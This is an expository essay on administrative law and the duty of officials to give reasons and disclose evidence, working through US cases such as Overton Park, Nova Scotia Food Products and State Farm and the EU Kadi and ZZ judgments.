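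Residents and conservation groups suspected that the Secretary had simply gone along with the Memphis City Council. The government submitted affidavits, written for the lawsuit, to show that he had made the decision himself and that the facts supported it. Two lower courts accepted them. The Supreme Court dismissed the affidavits as after-the-fact justifications and told the trial court to review the decision against the full record the Secretary had when he made it. It did not order him to write formal findings, because the statutes did not require any.

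This suggests an objection to the functional argument. If a court can read everything the official had, perhaps nobody needs his reasons. The record may also be more reliable, since it dates from before the dispute and no lawyer wrote it with the lawsuit in mind. The record alone is enough to show some defects. If the file on Overton Park had contained no study of any other route, the challengers could have argued that the Secretary had no basis for rejecting one.

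But a record usually contains more than the official relied on. The Court held that the Secretary could not treat ordinary savings as equal in importance to the park. A road through a park nearly always costs less, because the public already owns the land and nobody lives there. He could approve the route only if the alternatives presented unique problems, such as extraordinary costs. A reader who found an estimate of the cost of going around the park in the file could not tell whether the Secretary had asked if that cost was extraordinary or only if the park route was cheaper.

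The Court acknowledged that the bare record might not show which factors the Secretary had considered, and said that the trial court could ask for an explanation or even make officials testify. Courts usually avoid questioning officials about their thinking. If officials made findings at the time of the decision, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior before questioning them. Officials who give no reasons lose that protection, so they have a good incentive to write some. The Court also allowed the Secretary to prepare findings late, but warned that these would partly be an after-the-fact justification and that the trial court should read them critically.

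A record is also useful only if officials write things down and, unlike the agency in *Nova Scotia Food Products*, let challengers see the file. Law360's *1st Circ. Hints Trump Admin Sought To Skirt Review Of Cuts* reports that federal appeals judges repeatedly suggested that the government had tried to avoid review by issuing no written guidance before it began closing federal programs.

### Reasons before the deadline

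In 2010 T-Mobile applied to build a 108-foot cell phone tower, disguised as a pine tree, on residential land in Roswell, Georgia. The city's planning staff recommended approval. After a two-hour public hearing, the city council voted unanimously to refuse the application. Two days later the city sent T-Mobile a letter that gave no reason for the refusal but told the company how to obtain the minutes. Federal law gave T-Mobile 30 days from the refusal to sue, but the city did not publish the detailed minutes until day 26. T-Mobile sued three days later.

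In *T-Mobile South, LLC v. City of Roswell* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a city must give written reasons for refusing a cell tower. The statute required "substantial evidence" for a refusal, and a court cannot tell whether the evidence supports a city's reasons unless it knows what they are. The city could give its reasons in detailed minutes instead of the refusal letter, but it had to make them available at essentially the same time as the refusal, which Roswell had not done.

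The Roswell minutes show how hard it is to use a record in place of reasons. One council member said that other carriers had enough coverage and that the city need not level the playing field for T-Mobile. Another worried that the tower had no backup generator. A third said only that both sides had presented impressive information. The member who proposed the refusal objected to the tower's appearance, its height and its effect on the resale value of nearby homes. The statute let cities consider appearance but forbade them to discriminate unreasonably among phone companies, and the remark about other carriers might suggest such discrimination. It is unclear from the minutes which remark persuaded the others. The Court accepted minutes as a form of reasons but advised cities to write a short separate statement, partly because a judge might otherwise attribute to them a reason they never had.

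Chief Justice John Roberts dissented from the rule on timing. He argued that a court needs the reasons only when it reviews the decision, and that T-Mobile had sat through the hearing and paid for its own transcript. If a city later gave a surprising reason, he said, the evidence would not support it, and the company could amend its complaint. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered for the majority that the company would then have to sue based on guesses about the city's reasons. She added that the city could read the complaint before writing its reasons, and a court would have trouble telling those reasons from after-the-fact justifications.

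Roberts was probably right that T-Mobile had suffered little. Justice Samuel Alito, who joined the majority, also doubted that the delay had harmed the company, and the Court left the remedy to the lower court. But few people who are refused a permit or a benefit have brought a stenographer to the hearing, and the right to amend a complaint doesn't help someone who is still deciding whether to sue. The rule also puts little burden on cities. The deadline for suing starts when the city issues its refusal, and federal guidelines generally gave it 150 days to act on an application for a new tower, so it could hold back the refusal until it had written its reasons.

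### A contrived reason

A rule that holds agencies to their stated reasons encourages them to have lawyers write those reasons. A skeptic may therefore give little weight to the functional argument that stated reasons help people challenge decisions. On this view, the lawyers will state whichever reason is easiest to defend, and the challenger will spend her effort attacking it while the agency's real reason stays hidden.

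Something similar happened before the 2020 census. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the census would ask everyone about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau had predicted that the question would discourage some noncitizens from responding and recommended using other agencies' records instead. States, cities and civic groups sued, partly because an undercount would cost some states federal money.

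The government first gave the court a record that included the Justice Department's request. It then added a memo in which Ross disclosed that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and that his department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers argued that the record was still incomplete, and the government eventually agreed to add more than 12,000 pages. The Supreme Court recounts in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) that Ross began working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he had voting rights in mind. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his own job to "find the best rationale". The director tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration review office, without success. The Justice Department's civil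 rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff contributed heavily to the letter requesting the question.

The Court concluded by five votes to four that the only reason Ross had stated "seems to have been contrived", and sent the decision back to his department. A different majority had found that the evidence before Ross supported his choice and that he had explained it reasonably, so he would have won if the Court had looked only at the stated reason, as *Chenery* normally requires.

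The decision only partly answers the skeptic's objection. The Court said that an agency head may arrive with a policy already in mind and have lawyers work out a legal basis for it. An agency may also have political or other reasons that it does not state. But after this case, it may not give as its only reason one that did not genuinely explain the decision. An agency that adds one real but minor consideration to its official explanation would therefore probably be safe.

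The challengers also never learned the real reason for the decision. The trial court had found that Ross acted for reasons "unknown but unrelated" to the Voting Rights Act, and the Supreme Court did not identify them either. Even showing that the stated reason was false took thousands of internal documents, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts should rarely examine so large a record in a case of this kind. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, objected that the Court had never before overturned an agency's decision solely because it doubted that an adequate explanation was sincere. He feared that opponents of any policy could now allege a hidden motive and demand documents. Requiring strong evidence of bad faith limits that danger, but it also protects officials who hide their motives well.

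### Form letters

A boilerplate reason may be true and still fit so many cases that the person who receives it cannot tell why it applies to hers. In 2025, federal agencies used form letters to end research grants at the University of California. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California put the value of the terminated grants at $324 million. The government said it had decided each case individually, but the judge found that the letters did not explain how a project touched on a forbidden topic or otherwise fell outside the agency's priorities, or why the agency had changed its mind about funding it.

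A researcher could not easily answer such a letter, because to show that the agency had misread her project, she would have needed to know what it thought the project was about. The agencies had flagged grants by searching for keywords or looking at titles. *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions worth of California research grants* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reports that the keywords concerned diversity, gender, vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19, and that the screening affected more than a thousand of the university's grants.

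In June 2025 the district court issued a preliminary injunction, which required three agencies to restore grants while the case continued. It covered two groups of researchers. The first had received form letters that didn't explain why their particular grants were terminated, and the judge thought these terminations were probably arbitrary. The second had lost grants because of presidential orders against diversity programs, which raised a First Amendment free-speech claim.

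The case then became partly a dispute about which court could hear it. In *Motion for Reconsideration or Reconsideration En Banc* (2025), the researchers asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider a ruling that they said raised exceptionally important questions about the district courts' jurisdiction. In May 2026, the Ninth Circuit affirmed the injunction in part and reversed it in part in *Thakur v. Trump* (2026). The Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal on November 16, 2026 (CalMatters, *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies on UC researchers*, 2026). According to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026), this left in place the ruling that the cuts probably violated the First Amendment.

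These rulings concern only the temporary order. Both sides have asked the district court for a final judgment without a trial, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) listed a hearing for October 20, 2026. The free-speech claim depends on why the agencies chose these grants, and a researcher could not have learned that from a letter that did not connect her project to any topic.

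## A food safety rule with undisclosed data: Nova Scotia Food Products, 1977

In *Nova Scotia Food Products*, a company that smoked fish disputed a rule for its whole industry, whereas the life prisoners in *Doody* and the managers in *Chenery* disputed decisions about themselves. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the rule against the company because the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not disclosed the research behind it or answered the company's main objection.

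### The rule for smoked fish

The bacterium that causes botulism sometimes lives in fish, and its spores can survive light cooking and later produce a dangerous toxin. After several people caught botulism from freshwater fish in 1960 and 1963, the FDA suggested guidelines for smoking fish, and in October 1969 it proposed a binding rule. It used notice and comment, the ordinary American procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments from anyone interested, and then issues the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose.

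Judge Gurfein (1977), in *United States of America v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp*, describes the final rule of November 1970. Smokers had to heat fish for at least 30 minutes at 180°F (82°C) if the fish's moisture was 3.5 percent salt, or at 150°F (66°C) if it was 5 percent. Every fish had to reach the required temperature, so in practice smokers had to heat the whole batch above that temperature to make sure the coldest fish reached it. The rule covered every species except chub.

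Nova Scotia Food Products, which smoked whitefish, told the FDA that high temperatures would "completely destroy the product" for certain fish. It proposed that the agency do the necessary research and then set separate requirements for each species. The Bureau of Commercial Fisheries, another federal agency, also wanted requirements for each species and suggested that smokers could safely use lower temperatures if they added nitrite and salt. The FDA already allowed this for chub, which needed only 160°F at 3.5 percent salt if the smoker added nitrite.

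The FDA commissioner conceded that nobody had established adequate times, temperatures and salt levels for each species. But he concluded that the proposed requirements were the safest known and that the industry should not wait for better ones.

The company did not comply, and in April 1976 the government sued. The company admitted the violation but argued that the rule was invalid, partly because nobody could follow it and still produce whitefish that customers would buy. The trial court ordered the company to comply, but the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed that order in December 1977.

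### The undisclosed tests

The FDA had collected all the research itself and had shown none of it to the companies when it asked for their comments. It had not compiled a record at the time, so during the lawsuit officials reconstructed one from the agency's files and the memories of people who had worked on the rule.

Once the company saw the research, it objected that the FDA had relied on tests in which researchers injected ground fish with many millions of spores, far more than fish carry in nature. It said that much milder processing would be enough for fish with natural spore levels. This objection may have been wrong, since a safety test can reasonably use an exaggerated dose to leave a margin for error. But the FDA's scientists could have considered it in 1970 if the company had known enough to make it.

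The company tried to present evidence against the tests at trial. The judge excluded it because a court must assess a rule on the record that was before the agency, and the appeals court agreed. The company had not seen the tests in 1969, when it could have added criticism of them to the record, and by 1976 it was too late. In *Chenery*, holding the agency to its original reasons protected the challengers, but holding everyone to the original record hurts challengers unless the agency discloses its evidence while they can still add to that record.

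Gurfein held that the FDA should have disclosed the data. He reasoned that people cannot usefully comment on research they have not read, and that hiding it is "akin to rejecting comment altogether". He added that weak comments are unlikely to make an agency reconsider, which increases the risk of an arbitrary rule. He allowed exceptions for trade secrets and national security. He also answered the worry that disclosure would lead to endless rounds of argument, saying that one round of comments on the research would have been enough in this case.

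### The unanswered objection

The FDA also never replied to the claim that its rule would make whitefish unsaleable, or to the suggestion about nitrite. It may have believed that whitefish smokers could comply and stay in business, or it may have accepted that the rule would end their trade and thought the danger justified this. A company would need different evidence to answer each position. It could answer the first by sending the FDA fish that had been ruined by following the rule, but to answer the second it would have to show that smoked whitefish was not dangerous enough to justify what amounted to a ban.

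The company had some evidence about the danger. Eight cases of botulism from hot-smoked whitefish were reported between 1899 and 1964, all in 1960 and 1963 and all from vacuum-packed fish. The industry then stopped vacuum-packing, and there were no further cases from commercially prepared whitefish, although smokers processed 2.75 million pounds a year. Nova Scotia had been in business for about 56 years without causing a case.

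The FDA could have replied that a rare disease may disappear for years while the hazard remains. The same history includes some sixty years without a reported case before 1960. The company could have answered that vacuum-packing explained the change. Neither argument is conclusive, but the FDA's statement didn't address the question.

The court accepted that an overwhelming public interest could justify a rule even if it ruined the whitefish trade. But Gurfein wrote that "it is easy enough for an administrator to ban everything," and the court required the FDA to disclose whether it thought the rule was commercially feasible or was imposing it anyway.

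This duty does not require an agency to discuss every comment it receives. Gurfein quotes an earlier case in which the court asked only to see which major policy issues came up and why the agency reacted to them as it did. That is close to the *Porter* standard for planning decisions.

The court held the rule invalid for hot-smoked whitefish that was not vacuum-packed and dismissed the case against the company. It rejected the company's broader argument that the FDA had no power to make the rule.

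### How challenging a rule differs from challenging a decision

John Pierson could correct the minister's mistake about premeditation because he knew what had happened on the night he killed his parents. A challenger's own experience proves little about the facts behind a rule, which are usually general and often predictions about how people or products will behave under it. A fish smoker knows its own ovens and customers, but not how many spores survive 30 minutes at 160°F. Nova Scotia's long safety record doesn't show that another company's fish would be safe. To dispute such facts, outsiders need the agency's data and enough about its methods to look for errors.

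A rule can also be defective even when every fact behind it is correct. Even if the FDA's tests had proved that 180°F kills the spores, they would not have shown that so high a temperature was necessary. A company that smokes fish and wants to argue for nitrite and 160°F needs to know whether the FDA considered that option and, if so, what it thought was wrong with it. The company also needed to know how the FDA had weighed safety against cost. It could not tell whether the FDA had decided to sacrifice the whitefish trade, so it could not dispute that decision.

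Disclosure is easier for a rule in one respect, because a single disclosure can serve everyone the rule affects. The FDA could have published its research once for every fish-smoking company in the country, while Florida had to explain each Medicaid termination separately. But when a rule affects many people, each has less incentive to use what the agency discloses. In the fish case, a company whose product was at stake and a trade association were willing to fight. A consumer who liked smoked whitefish would have been unlikely to hire a microbiologist. Rules that harm each person only a little may therefore go unchallenged even when the agency has disclosed everything.

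It is best for the agency to disclose its data before it adopts the rule, just as the prisoners in *Doody* needed the gist before the minister set their terms. Early disclosure matters even more for rules, because a mistake in one affects everyone subject to it for as long as the rule lasts.

### The alternative nobody discussed

In 1977 the U.S. Department of Transportation required carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect people in a crash without any action on their part. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the department's auto safety agency, estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It expected carmakers to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but by 1981 they were planning automatic belts for about 99 percent, and people could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The agency concluded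 that the requirement would cost about $1 billion and might do little for safety, so it withdrew the requirement before it took effect.

Insurance companies challenged the withdrawal. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, Justice White (1983) wrote that a problem with detachable belts was a reason to stop accepting those belts, not to abandon the whole requirement. The agency still thought that airbags worked, so the logical response was to require them, but its explanation never mentioned that option. Lawyers for the car industry raised several objections to requiring airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars, but the Court dismissed these as after-the-fact justifications. All nine justices agreed on this point.

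White listed four defects that would normally make a rule arbitrary. Challengers need different information to show each of them:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. Challengers usually can't show this unless they know the agency's grounds.
- The agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. The insurers could show this by reading the agency's explanation, because they already knew about airbags.
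- The agency's explanation runs counter to the evidence before it. Challengers need to see that evidence, which the fish smokers could not do.
- The explanation is too implausible to be the result of a difference in view or of the agency's expertise. This is sometimes clear from the explanation alone.

The Court did not require agencies to discuss every conceivable alternative. It emphasized that airbags were already an option under the existing rule. Similarly, the FDA already allowed the nitrite method for chub. Neither case settles how far an agency must consider an idea that it has never accepted anywhere.

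The justices split five to four over whether the agency had adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts. In surveys of Volkswagen Rabbits, 34 percent of people with manual belts used them, compared with 84 percent of people with automatic belts. The agency replied that the cars with automatic belts had an interlock, which discouraged people from detaching the belts by preventing the car from starting when they were unfastened, and that buyers of these cars were not typical. The Court left that judgment to the agency. The point about the interlock seems weaker than the point about the buyers, because Chevettes sold in 1980 no longer had the interlock and usage was still 31 percent for manual belts and 70 percent for automatic ones. The majority instead faulted the agency for not considering that an automatic belt keeps working once someone reattaches it, so people who wear belts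 only occasionally might use it much more often.

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this issue, thought the explanation adequate. He noted that the change seemed related to the election of a new president, and that a new administration may reasonably give more weight to costs or public resistance. His point is a good objection to treating every dispute about a rule as one about evidence. Disclosing more data cannot settle how much money a life is worth. But an agency can disclose that it has changed its priorities, so that opponents know to argue about those.

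The insurers eventually got a different result. According to a later Justice Department brief, the Secretary of Transportation adopted a new version of the standard that required automatic protection in all new cars after a four-year phase-in starting in September 1986.

### Why rule-makers might owe less

Legislatures make the most important general rules and usually don't have to explain them. Gurfein acknowledged this when he wrote that agencies do not have "quite the prerogative of obscurantism reserved to legislatures". In *State Farm*, the Department of Transportation argued that courts should be as lenient with its rules as they are with statutes. The Supreme Court refused, because Congress had given the agency a limited task and the agency had to show that it was carrying it out. Voters can also remove legislators, but they can't directly remove the officials who write agency rules.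 And a statute may have no single set of grounds to disclose, because hundreds of legislators can vote for it for different reasons.

European Union law takes a middle position. The EU treaties require reasons even for legislation, but since the *Beus* case of 1968 the Court of Justice has accepted briefer reasons for general measures. The preamble may describe just the general situation that led to the measure and its general aims. The fish smokers already knew that botulism was dangerous and that the FDA wanted to prevent it, so they would have learned nothing new from a preamble like that.

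In the United States, the duty to disclose data also has a disputed legal basis. It goes back to *Portland Cement* (1973), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, faulted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for not releasing the test results behind its emission limits for cement plants in time for comment. *Taking the Path Less Travelled* (Brooker, 2016) recounts that the EPA adopted the limits in December 1971 and released details of at least one test only the following April. But the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs notice and comment, doesn't mention data. It requires a notice that gives the substance of the proposal or describes the issues, an opportunity to comment, and a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), decided a few months after *Nova Scotia*, the Supreme Court held that courts generally may not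 require procedures beyond those in the statute.

In 2008, Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, raised this objection in *American Radio Relay League v. FCC*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had allowed companies to deliver internet access over power lines, and amateur radio operators feared interference. The agency relied on five studies by its own staff but blacked out parts of them. One heading, "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL", referred to the power-line technology and was left visible, but the FCC had removed the text under it. The court ordered the agency to release the full studies for comment. Kavanaugh agreed that precedent required this, but he wrote that the duty to disclose stood "on a shaky legal foundation" and was inconsistent with the statute.

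The majority answered that it was not inventing a procedure, because the statutory right to comment already includes a right to see the studies on which an agency relies. A third judge added that a court must review the whole record, and can't do so if the agency has cut out the unfavorable parts. Kavanaugh's objection was mainly about whether courts or Congress should create the duty to disclose. He accepted that disclosure might make sense as policy in some cases.

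Brooker suggests replacing the court-made duty with requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for government records. That would rest on a clear statute. But the radio operators had already made such a request, and the FCC had sent them the blacked-out pages, citing an exemption for internal deliberations. The court thought the exemption did not cover this material, but a commenter who has to win a lawsuit to get the studies may receive them too late to comment.

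The duty also leaves a gap, because it covers only the studies an agency relies on. The third judge noted that an agency could keep a staff study out of the record by declining to rely on it. An agency with one favorable and one unfavorable study therefore has some incentive to use only the favorable one.

### Do these duties slow agencies down?

Many American scholars believe that agencies now struggle to make rules, a problem they call ossification. They blame mainly the courts, but also the White House and Congress. They argue that an agency that expects a lawsuit spends years collecting evidence and answering comments, and then abandons its proposal or avoids making rules altogether. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, cite a well-known example from auto safety. The agency in *State Farm* lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over recalls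 of defective cars, and it shifted almost entirely to recalls.

To find out whether such cases are typical, Yackee and Yackee collected the notice-and-comment rules that the U.S. Department of the Interior proposed and adopted from 1950 to 1990. They compared the years up to 1975 with the later period, when ossification had supposedly set in. The average number of rules per year rose by more than 50 percent. The department finalized 89 percent of its proposals in the earlier period and 88 percent in the later one. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for ossification was mixed and fairly weak, and that agencies could still make rules relatively quickly.

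Agencies differed widely from these averages. The Fish and Wildlife Service increased its rule-making by over 170 percent, largely because the Endangered Species Act of 1973 required it to list protected species. The Bureau of Indian Affairs adopted 36 percent fewer final rules per year, and the share of its proposals that became final fell from 89 to 78 percent. Yackee and Yackee think that changes in what Congress wanted explain much of this. If so, the overall increase is less reassuring, because new statutes could have increased the number of rules even if each one had become harder to make. The count also gives a routine listing the same weight as a contested safety standard.

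Other studies also found little sign of a general slowdown. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, a 2010 paper by the same two scholars, examined all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It found that procedural constraints might even speed rules up, although this effect seemed to fade or reverse for long-pending proposals. The law-review site Jotwell describes two earlier studies. One, of 150 EPA rules, found that White House review was barely associated with how long a rule took. The other, of 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back to agencies, concluded that this did not significantly impede the agencies' goals. *A Race for the Regs*, which covers 1997 to 2014, found that agencies finished rules faster when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and faster still when Congress had set a deadline. Political support may therefore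 affect speed a good deal.

Richard Pierce, a law professor, was not persuaded. In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, he argues that we should judge how long is too long for a rulemaking partly by asking experts in each agency's work, and that many of them describe serious problems. Their testimony is useful because they may know about rules that an agency never proposed, which counts of rules miss. But experts who wanted those rules may be inclined to blame procedure when the agency didn't propose them.

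None of these studies isolates the effect of the two duties in *Nova Scotia*. They measure the combined effect of many constraints, or the effect of White House review. Disclosing data is probably one of the easier requirements to meet, because the agency already has the data. Answering major objections takes more work, and a hostile industry can add to that work by raising more of them. In the fish case, though, the FDA had time for another round of comments. It took almost 13 months to turn its proposal into a rule and then waited more than five years before suing the company.

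## Sanctions based on secret evidence: the Kadi litigation, 2008 to 2013

In *Nova Scotia*, Judge Gurfein accepted that an agency might keep its research secret for national security reasons. European courts had to decide how far such an exception can go when Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman accused of supporting Al-Qaeda, had his money frozen by the European Union. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, started from a principle it had stated in an ordinary employment case.

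### A football trainer's diploma

Georges Heylens, a Belgian, worked in France as a football trainer. The job required a French diploma or a foreign one that the French authorities recognized as equivalent. They refused to recognize his Belgian diploma and gave no reasons. A trainers' union took him to court in Lille, and that court asked the Court of Justice whether the refusal was compatible with EU law, which lets citizens of one member state work in another.

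In *Unectef v Georges Heylens and others* (1987), the Court of Justice held that Heylens must be able to challenge the refusal in court and to find out the reasons for it. The authorities were allowed to consider only what his diploma showed about his knowledge and qualifications, given the nature and length of his training. They might have refused because the Belgian course was too short, which could be lawful, or to protect French trainers from competition, which was not. Without the reasons, Heylens could not have known which it was.

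The Court has since restated the principle many times. In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), it explained that a person needs the reasons to defend his rights and to decide "whether there is any point in his applying to the court". The judges also need them to review the decision. The House of Lords relied on similar reasoning in *Doody*. EU law allows an authority to wait until the person asks for its reasons, so it is less strict about timing than the American rule on cell towers.

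### The freeze and the 2008 judgment

On October 12, 2001, a month after the attacks on New York and Washington, the US Treasury named Kadi as a terrorist. Five days later, at the request of the United States, a committee of the UN Security Council added him to its list of people associated with Osama bin Laden and Al-Qaeda. UN members must freeze the assets of everyone on that list. Two days after that, the European Commission, the EU's executive, added Kadi to the EU's own list, and nobody told him why he had been listed.

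He sued in December 2001. The EU's lower court, now called the General Court, dismissed his case in 2005. It reasoned that the EU had no choice but to carry out the UN's decision, so reviewing the freeze would mean reviewing the Security Council's decision. It checked only for breaches of the few rules of international law that bind even the UN, and found none.

The Court of Justice reversed that judgment in September 2008. It held that EU courts must review every EU measure for compliance with fundamental rights, even one that carries out a UN decision. This review could not work unless the EU told Kadi the grounds for listing him and let him respond. The EU did not have to do so before it first listed him, since someone who knows that a freeze is coming can move the money, but it had to do so at the time of the listing or as soon as possible afterwards. After seven years it still had not.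 The Court annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi but left it in force for up to three months to give the EU time to correct its mistakes.

### The summary of reasons

The UN committee then released a summary of its reasons, a few paragraphs long, and the Commission sent it to Kadi on October 22, 2008. He had until November 10 to comment. He disputed every allegation and supplied documents, including some showing that Switzerland, Turkey and Albania had decided not to pursue him for supporting terrorism or financial crime. He also asked to see the evidence.

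On November 28 the Commission kept Kadi on the list, effective from May 2002. In its regulation, it said only that it had carefully considered his comments and that his association with Al-Qaeda justified the listing. It did not reply to his individual points until ten days later, in a letter.

The Commission could not have shown Kadi the evidence, because it had received only the summary. The evidence was with the UN committee or the country that had proposed the listing. The functional argument depends on the decision-maker knowing its own grounds when the affected person does not, but here the Commission knew little more than Kadi did. It could truthfully say that it had listed him because the UN committee had made these allegations, without knowing whether any of them was true.

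Kadi sued again, and in 2010 the General Court annulled the new regulation. It found that the Commission had respected his rights only in a "purely formal and superficial sense", because it considered itself bound by the UN committee and never seriously thought of departing from it. The Commission, the Council of the EU and the United Kingdom appealed, and 13 other member states supported them.

### The 2013 test

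In *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the appeals but corrected the reasoning of the lower court, the General Court, which had treated the failure to disclose the evidence as a breach in itself. The Court of Justice held that the Commission did not break the law by failing to disclose evidence it never had, but that it could not defend the freeze in court with allegations it was unable to support.

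The test first requires the stated reasons to be "individual, specific and concrete", so they must explain why the authority is sanctioning this particular person. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) describes the Court's case law on this duty as relatively consistent. If the person responds, the authority must examine the response carefully and impartially, and it may have to ask the UN committee for more information. It does not have to answer every point in detail.

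If the person goes to court, the judges must also check whether the allegations have a sound factual basis. The authority has the burden of proof, but it only has to produce enough evidence to support each allegation, not everything behind it. If it produces none, the judges compare the summary with the person's answer and the authority's reply, and disregard any allegation that this material does not establish.

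One allegation is enough to uphold the listing if it is specific, supported by evidence and serious enough by itself. The Court justified this rule by the preventive purpose of an asset freeze. But the rule gives officials a reason to make many allegations, because the listed person has to defeat every one, like a challenger facing an agency that can switch grounds. The authority bears the burden of proof, which makes each allegation more likely to fail, but making many allegations still favors the authority.

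Secret evidence requires further steps:

1. The judges can ask for any relevant evidence, and the authority cannot refuse them on the ground that it is confidential.
2. They decide for themselves whether security or international relations really prevent the authority from showing it to the person.
3. If the secrecy is not justified, the authority may disclose the evidence. If it still refuses, the judges decide the case on the disclosed material alone.
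4. If the secrecy is justified, the judges look for a compromise, such as giving the person a summary of the evidence.
5. Whether or not he gets a summary, they decide how far his inability to respond reduces the weight of the secret evidence.

The third step discourages unnecessary secrecy, because an authority that withholds evidence without good reason cannot rely on it. The fifth step applies even when the secrecy is justified.

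### The five allegations

The UN committee's summary made five allegations against Kadi.

- **The foundation.** Kadi was a founding trustee of the Muwafaq Foundation and directed its activities. The committee alleged that the foundation had operated under an organization that preceded Al-Qaeda, and had joined Al-Qaeda itself in 2001. The Court found this specific enough, because it named the foundation and described Kadi's role and the alleged link. Kadi admitted his role but supplied the foundation's constitution, to show that its aims were charitable, and documents indicating that it had stopped work by 1998. The Commission replied that an inactive foundation still existed legally and could have joined Al-Qaeda. It had no evidence that this one had.
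- **The European director.** In 1992 Kadi hired a man named Al-Ayadi to run the foundation's European offices. Julaidan, who had fought alongside bin Laden in the 1980s, had recommended him, and the committee alleged that Al-Ayadi was working under agreements with bin Laden. This was specific too. Kadi agreed that he had hired Al-Ayadi but said that he knew Julaidan from a training project for refugees and had no cause to suspect either man in 1992. The Court thought the allegation might have justified the first listing. Without further support, however, an appointment made in 1992 could not justify keeping Kadi on the list in 2008.
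- **The militant's statement.** The committee relied on a statement in 1995 by Talad Fuad Kassem, the leader of a militant group, that the foundation had supported fighters in Bosnia. This was specific because it identified the speaker, the time and the kind of support. Kadi said that he did not know Kassem. The Commission thought that irrelevant, but it produced nothing that would let the judges assess whether the statement was accurate.
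- **The bank.** Kadi was a major shareholder in a bank in Sarajevo where, according to the committee, people "may have" planned an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia. The General Court had criticized this as vague. The Court of Justice considered it specific, because a listing may rest on suspicion provided that the suspicion turns out to be justified. Kadi submitted auditors' reports and the findings of a financial analyst working for a Swiss magistrate, none of which, he said, suggested that the bank had financed terrorism. The Commission had no evidence of any planning sessions.
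- **The Albanian companies.** The committee alleged that Kadi owned several companies in Albania that passed money to extremists or employed them. This was too vague, because it did not name the companies or the extremists, or give any dates.

Four of the five allegations were therefore specific enough, but none justified the freeze. The UN had already removed Kadi from its list in October 2012. The Court explained that an annulment could still benefit a person in his position, because it treats the listing as if it had never existed and may help restore his reputation.

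Specific reasons helped Kadi only where he could check them. Once he knew which foundation and bank the committee meant, he could look for closing documents and audits. He had nothing comparable to look for in Albania. Kassem's alleged statement was specific, but Kadi could not know why a man he had never met would say such a thing. He needed to know where the committee got the statement, which a summary of the allegations did not include.

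The case also shows why the burden of proof matters. Neither Kadi's documents nor any others could prove that no one had ever discussed an attack at the bank. If he had needed to disprove the allegation, he would have lost even with a very specific statement of reasons.

### ZZ and the minimum that must be disclosed

Six weeks before the second Kadi judgment, the Court of Justice ruled on the minimum an authority must tell someone about a decision against them. ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen, had lived lawfully in Britain for 15 years and had a British wife and eight children. The Home Secretary canceled his right of residence in 2005 while he was in Algeria, and officials turned him back when he returned in 2006 because they considered him a threat to public security.

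ZZ appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a British court that can hear secret evidence. The commission concluded that he had been involved in terrorist activities with the Armed Islamic Group's network in 1995 and 1996. It gave him an open judgment and put the rest of its reasons in a closed judgment, which only the Home Secretary and two security-cleared lawyers received. In the open judgment, the commission acknowledged that he had learned "little of the case against" him and nothing about the critical issues.

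He had learned that Belgian police had found some of his belongings in premises rented by a known extremist, where there were also weapons. The Home Secretary had also disclosed allegations about his stays in Italy and Belgium, his contacts and large sums of money. The judges found his answers to these other allegations credible to some extent, but rejected his denial that he had belonged to the network, for reasons he was not allowed to read.

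The English Court of Appeal asked the Court of Justice whether ZZ had to be told the essence of the grounds even if the British authorities and courts had seen all the evidence and concluded that telling him would harm state security. The Court of Justice answered that he had to be told "in any event", because otherwise he could not use his right to challenge the decision. English lawyers usually call the essence of the grounds the *gist*, a summary of secret material that tells the affected person the substance of the case against him.

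The Court treated the evidence behind the grounds differently. An authority may withhold this evidence if it proves to a court that disclosure would endanger someone or reveal investigative methods. The person might therefore learn that the government believes he raised money for a certain group in 1995 without learning who said so.

This distinction explains why the two judgments appear to differ. In *Kadi*, the Court listed a summary of the secret evidence as one possible compromise, while in *ZZ* it required disclosure of the essence of the grounds. Kadi was already entitled to the UN's summary of reasons, so the compromise concerned only the evidence behind those reasons.

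The Court was less clear about what should happen if the state still refuses to reveal the essence, leaving national courts to draw "the appropriate conclusions". It also said that disclosure must take account of the need to keep evidence confidential. When the case returned to the Court of Appeal, that court held that confidentiality can affect how the authority conveys the essence but cannot justify withholding it, according to WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2014). The legal website Judging the Charter argues that the rule should apply widely, because the Court expressed it in broad terms even though the case concerned exclusion from a country.

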